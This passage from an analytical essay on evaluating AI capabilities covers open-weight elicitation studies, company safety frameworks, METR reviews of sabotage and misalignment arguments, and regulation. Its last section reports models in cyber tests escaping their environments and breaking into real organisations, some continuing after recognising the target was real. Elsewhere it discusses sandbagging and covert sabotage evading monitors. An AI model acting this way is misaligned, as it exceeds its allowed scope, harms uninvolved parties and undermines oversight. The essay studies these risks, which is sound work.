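P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where P(k) is the share of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the success rate of one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a model with p = 20% would pass 75% after seven attempts. For gpt-oss they estimated that it would take 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws in private, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably alert its owner.

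Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of available open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers hadn't given the other models the same further training, so the true difference was probably smaller than they measured. They also warned, as critics of marginal risk do, that repeated small gains could eventually put open-weight models over the threshold.

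OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the work rather than repeat it, because the training took so many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers could therefore point out weaknesses in the method, but they didn't independently measure how capable the model could become.

### Whether OpenAI's effort sets a limit

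Few outsiders in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's staff and training software. The company had also trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning on general tasks before the study began, so it had probably already made most of the easy improvements.

Models with less of this training may have more to gain. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open-weight model, to solve hacking challenges. Its first-attempt success rate on one benchmark rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that another open-weight model will gain as little from training as gpt-oss did.

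One participant in the online discussion suggested a way to estimate how much a model could gain from elicitation its developer hasn't done. Developers train models heavily on tasks with clear answers, such as programming exercises, and much less on messy real-world work. An evaluator could cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on the messy work as it already does on the exercises. This would give a rough upper limit on what current methods could elicit, if the evaluator can tell which exercises are about as hard as the real task.

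gpt-oss's mistakes are a reason to doubt that OpenAI found the limit of the model's hacking ability. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed answers too early. Wallace and colleagues attributed these mistakes to weak general ability, which they thought explained why training on hacking hadn't helped. But METR's guidelines treat some similar mistakes, such as submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, as easy to fix. If later scaffolds prevent them, gpt-oss could get better at hacking without more training on it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scaffolds were simple and that other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. However, the mistakes persisted after OpenAI's extensive general training, so they may be harder to fix than they look.

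OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining, and the study didn't test the effect of restoring the missing data. The researchers did find that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This suggests that restoring the data wouldn't improve gpt-oss quickly, but it doesn't rule out a slow improvement.

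Outsiders can also fine-tune open-weight models on the outputs of other models. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that this can raise the open-weight models' harmful capabilities, even when the outputs come from safeguarded models. The capabilities people can eventually get from gpt-oss may therefore depend partly on closed models that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it.

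I think the study supports OpenAI's decision mainly by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The study is a good estimate of what a well-equipped team could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but a poor guide to what many teams could do with it by 2028. The comparison should hold up better over time, because most new tools that improve gpt-oss will also improve the other models.

### How quickly new releases overtake old ones

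Better tools for old weights matter less if attackers can soon download a better model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a general index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

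Earlier gaps at release were similar, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier, so the gap between open-weight models and the best models in existence could be longer.

The gap in hacking also looks longer. In October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months. AISI had estimated 4 to 7 months that summer, down from 6 to 10 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to the public tests.

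Even the longer estimates are short compared with the two years in the stolen-weights argument. If the time horizon for hacking keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in two years (2^(24/4.7)). If today's best free model can handle one-hour hacking tasks and free models keep pace with closed ones, a new free model in two years will handle tasks of about 34 hours. Better tools would have to improve the old model about 34-fold for it to keep up, but a 20-fold increase in budget improved AISI's models only about six or seven times. The new model would probably also make better use of the new tools.

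An attacker may not need expensive equipment to switch to a newer model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

Old weights would matter much more if companies stopped publishing new ones, for example because governments banned further releases. Attackers would then have to rely on the models they already had, and the danger could grow mainly through better tools. An old model could also remain the most useful one for some purposes if developers removed the relevant knowledge from its successors. That seems more likely in biology than in hacking, where Kimi K3.1 Pro far outperformed its predecessor despite Moonshot's attempt to limit its skills.

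If recent trends continue, freely available models would catch up with a stolen closed model within months, or somewhat later if the company hadn't yet released it. The theft would therefore add the most danger soon after it happened, and for that period an estimate based on current methods is more useful than a forecast of the tools available in two years.

As AISI points out, the gap also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But attackers can close some of the gap by spending more. If 20 times as many tokens are worth 8 to 13 months of progress, a free model that is six months behind could, with a large budget, match what the leading closed model does with a small one. Defenders who wait for free models to catch up on equal budgets may therefore start too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported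 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

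## Which question developers, outside evaluators and regulators answer in practice

AI companies rarely say which capability their tests measure, but you can usually infer it from the threat they are testing for. For weapons and cyberattacks, they test what people could get from a model, and they differ in how far they allow for theft of the model and for better tools. To know whether a model could act against its developer, they would have to know what it could do if it tried. They rely more on argument than on test scores to judge that.

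### What the companies ask of their own tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. It lists capability thresholds and the protection Anthropic thinks each one calls for. A model reaches the lower of two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights. The argument therefore has to cover both what current tools can elicit and what later tools could draw out after release.

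The higher weapons threshold concerns a model that could do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars to spend. Anthropic expects that such a team could modify stolen weights. It thinks a developer would probably need roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

For misalignment, Anthropic asks whether a model with extensive access could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or inadvertently. This is very close to asking what the model could do if it tried. The sabotage must substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, and Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A model that can write a backdoor but can't hide it would therefore probably not meet this standard.

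Anthropic recommends these standards to the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them if other developers don't. It reasons that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moves. It does promise a risk report every three to six months, a schedule that suits a hosted service, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

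The policy used to cover elicitation in more detail. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and to use models without safety training. They had to at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, and to forecast informally how much improvements in elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic now says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it requires a strong argument instead of a set procedure. This lets testers drop methods that no longer work. But it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company fine-tuned its model than whether its argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

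OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, describes the attacker more directly. Testers try to approximate everything that the expected attacker could extract from the model, using its highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses. They also match the test to the access that attackers will have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. For a hosted model, the result therefore measures what current tools can elicit when the model almost never refuses. For an open-weight model, it estimates capability after release.

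OpenAI makes some allowance for later tools by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, quotes that passage and describes a plan to combine cheap automated tests with occasional, more rigorous "Deep Dives". A lower bound is only useful if the company also acts on capabilities its tests may have missed. OpenAI did so at least once in 2026, when its results and its experts could no longer rule out that a model had Critical cyber capability, its highest level. It reached this conclusion without requiring the model to pass a test at that level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI announced the conclusion the day after reaching it.

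The framework has much less on what a model could do for its own reasons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. The critic at ailabwatch welcomed the categories but worried that a model might undermine safeguards without anyone noticing, and that OpenAI had no real plan for this. In May 2026, when introducing a separate document on legal requirements, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

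In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels and runs early-warning evaluations for them. It sets each alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This applies Clymer's interval-testing argument and has the same weakness if elicitation suddenly improves. Testers give the model scaffolding and other aids so that they measure the systems people are likely to build with it. On misalignment, Google DeepMind asks whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control, and describes its approach as exploratory.

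Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has to meet a different standard because it publishes the model's weights. Its most informative result is the hacking score of the version trained with cyberattack material left in, which roughly indicates how much hacking ability others could restore to the published model.

| Developer | Version tested | Tools and further training | Allowance for later improvement | What the result mainly measures |
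|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For cyber tests, often the safety-trained model without filters or monitoring; sometimes a helpful-only version | Left to the argument in each risk report since version 3 of its policy | New risk report every three to six months | Currently elicitable capability for users; capability after release where theft is a threat; capability if trying for sabotage |
| OpenAI | A version that almost never refuses, without production filters | Best current scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Treats each result as a lower bound | Currently elicitable capability; capability after release for open weights |
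| Google DeepMind | Varies; its first published tests used safety-trained models | Scaffolding and other aids that users are likely to have | Alert thresholds set below the critical level | Currently elicitable capability until the next test |
| Moonshot (cyber test) | The published model, and one trained without the removal of cyber material | Source code, a hint and three attempts | The second version's score | Currently elicitable capability, and a partial estimate of capability after release |

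Each company has a reasonable procedure for assessing what a subscriber could get from its model, but none of these procedures produces a dated forecast of what a well-funded group could get from a stolen copy two years later. Anthropic comes closest by including theft in its weapons thresholds, but it judges the danger of a stolen model today, so the stolen-weights argument still applies.

### Results that readers cannot interpret

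A framework describes what a company intends to do, but readers depend on the company's reports to learn what it did. Bowen and colleagues examined the safety disclosures of leading companies in early 2025 and found that the companies rarely evaluated a model both before and after adding safeguards, their methods weren't standardised, and many published results were too vague to inform policy. Bowen and colleagues want companies to be required to disclose results from before and after adding safeguards to approved government bodies, and to meet minimum standards for what they tell the public.

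A reader who had both results could tell a weak model from a well-guarded one. But the results still wouldn't show what the model could do if it tried, because either version could hold back.

The critic at ailabwatch made a different complaint in a separate 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, arguing that the results companies do publish mostly don't support their conclusions. According to the post, models often scored well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores still indicated safety. The critic also thought the companies drew out too little of what their models could do and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

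METR (2026) made a more specific version of the complaint about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the section arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research did not adequately support that conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic's public version to match them in substance. An outside review can evidently get a company to improve its argument, but improving the evidence is harder, especially if the reviewer has no time or access to collect its own.

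METR's tests of Anthropic's next models show how much an outside evaluator now depends on the developer. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research and development. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's ability quickly, but it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on the model's mistakes, which included sometimes misreading nuanced instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. It also relied on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic.

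Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own information to assess Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided its scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about capabilities and safeguards, and let METR interview a member of staff. METR had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests to supplement this information. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

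This is a sensible use of a small team's time, because a developer can run far more tests than METR can. It also means that if Anthropic's testers drew out too little of the model's ability on all 212 benchmarks, METR's assessment would contain the same error.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is more explicit about elicitation than the other official documents. Companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and try to minimise both poor elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. They can do this by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolding, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning.

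The code also requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the tools and scaffolding of its expected use. Companies must include a safety margin when they set their risk levels, which should allow for poor elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment.

A company that follows the code has to consider all three capabilities in principle, but the result depends heavily on which attackers it includes in its scenarios. The invented model, tested on 40 cyber tasks, solved 30% as a helpful-only version and 45% after fine-tuning, and forecasters expected 65% in two years. The danger threshold was 50%. A company that considers only lone customers of a hosted service could defend using the 30% figure plus a modest margin. If it includes a criminal group with stolen weights, it has to start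 from 45% and add enough for later tools, which will put the model over the threshold. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

American rules leave more to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The first requirement roughly corresponds to what later tools could draw out of a model after release, and the second to what a model could do if it tried. But the law is about disclosure, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly developers must try to elicit a model's capabilities.

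Developers who follow NIST's voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk, whose second draft appeared in January 2025, first identify the people likely to misuse a model, and then measure the risk with those people's skills and resources in mind. The guidance covers theft of the model's weights under a separate objective. It is only about misuse, so it mostly leaves out models that act on their own.

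### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public attempt by a company to argue that its models won't cause a catastrophe on their own. It divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Several others concern the models' inclinations, for instance that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, such as the chance that monitoring and code review would stop a harmful act in time.

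In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

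To see why the verdict depends on capability if trying, it helps to write the risk as a product:

R = M × C × U,

where M is the chance that the model has a harmful aim, C is the chance that it could achieve that aim covertly if it tried, and U is the chance that nobody would stop it in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer wants R to be at most 0.1%. If the evidence about the model's aims can't bring M below 20%, and the evidence about monitoring can't bring U below 50%, then C has to be 1% or less. The weaker the case for good intentions and good monitoring, the more the conclusion has to rest on what the model is unable to do.

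The other two capabilities can't fill this gap. Evaluators learn almost nothing about C when the model refuses a user's request to sabotage the developer. What a thief could add to the weights by 2028 also matters little here, because the model inside Anthropic has only the training and tools Anthropic gave it.

Multiplying the three numbers is a problem because they aren't independent. A model with a harmful aim has a reason to hide its ability, so a low score is less reassuring in the case that matters. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that the model has a harmful aim and, independently, a 10% chance that it has strong covert ability. If it has the ability, the tests reveal it 90% of the time when the model has no harmful aim and only 30% of the time when it has one. If the model gets a low score, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it has the ability is about 2.4% and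 the chance that it has a harmful aim is about 21%. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, but the chance that it has both is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.922, or about 1.5%, which is three times as high.

Evaluators can reduce this error with the methods that worked on locked models, especially training on good demonstrations before testing. Such training is harder for covert sabotage than for a hacking challenge, because someone has to demonstrate sabotage that nobody notices and then check that the model has matched it. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report's argument the possibility that the model has stronger covert capabilities, or is more aware of evaluations, than the company believes.

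METR's review also relied more on Anthropic's evidence than readers might infer from its verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's review. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers in a full external review could publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company.

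METR had reasoned similarly before. In October 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its assessment partly on the limited capabilities of Opus 4. Anthropic's policy also allows the developer's case to be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do if sabotage is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations.

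An argument from limited capability gets weaker with each new model, and there are signs that this one won't hold for long. Two weeks after the misalignment review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models that speed up AI research. METR had much fuller access this time, including extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

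That threshold is unusual because testing a model isn't enough to settle whether it has been met. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' growth in one, so if effective computing power used to grow 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. On November 10 Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

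This approach avoids some problems of elicitation. If thousands of staff use a model every day on work the company badly wants done, the pace of research reflects whatever capabilities they have managed to elicit. But the pace is little evidence of whether the models could carry out sabotage, since nobody at Anthropic is trying to get them to do that.

A model's written reasoning may be better evidence, because a plan to underperform might appear in it. In its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR could read the raw reasoning of the companies' internal models.

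### What thorough elicitation can cost

To find out what a model can do, testers usually remove some of its safeguards and give it realistic tools. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into the systems of uninvolved organisations during cybersecurity tests.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) gave its account of the Hugging Face intrusion. To estimate its models' maximum ability, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and had switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

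Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

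The models in these runs had their ordinary safety training, unlike helpful-only versions, and lacked only the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public models. The training didn't prevent the break-ins, mostly because the models believed that the targets were part of the exercise. At OpenAI, by contrast, reduced refusals may have contributed, though its account gives no comparison with an unmodified model.

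That belief doesn't explain all of the models' behaviour, because Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the open internet, but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautious about reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases, and found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

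A review of transcripts that the first search had missed found one more break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the search found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

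The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem in late July, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2 of the 19 events the institute identified. Nobody had told the models how they could and couldn't use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, again because the test was connected to the internet by mistake.

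The settings that made these tests informative also made them dangerous. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, but with those safeguards on, the tests would have measured them as well as the model. A version fine-tuned to hack, which gives the best estimate of what a thief could get from the weights, would be even more dangerous if it escaped. The testers who most need an accurate figure therefore have to build and run the most harmful version of the model, and protect it accordingly.

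Isolating the tests and monitoring them live takes money and staff time, and it can delay work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls on its infrastructure. The institute is now building controls to restrict when models can reach the internet, and monitoring that can block them in real time (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). Containment also makes the tests less realistic, which matters most for the results. A model without internet access can't look up a technique or fetch a tool that a criminal's copy could, so a contained test may give too low a score unless the testers supply those things themselves.

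The incidents also provided evidence about capability that the test scores didn't contain. OpenAI's models were supposed to solve set problems, and no one had asked them to leave their environment or attack another company. They did so because it served their goal. Although that goal came from the test, this behaviour is closer to showing what the models could do if they tried than a score on assigned tasks is. It also sets a minimum for what such models could do against a real company's defences. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion, saying that abilities measured on simulated networks carry over to real ones.
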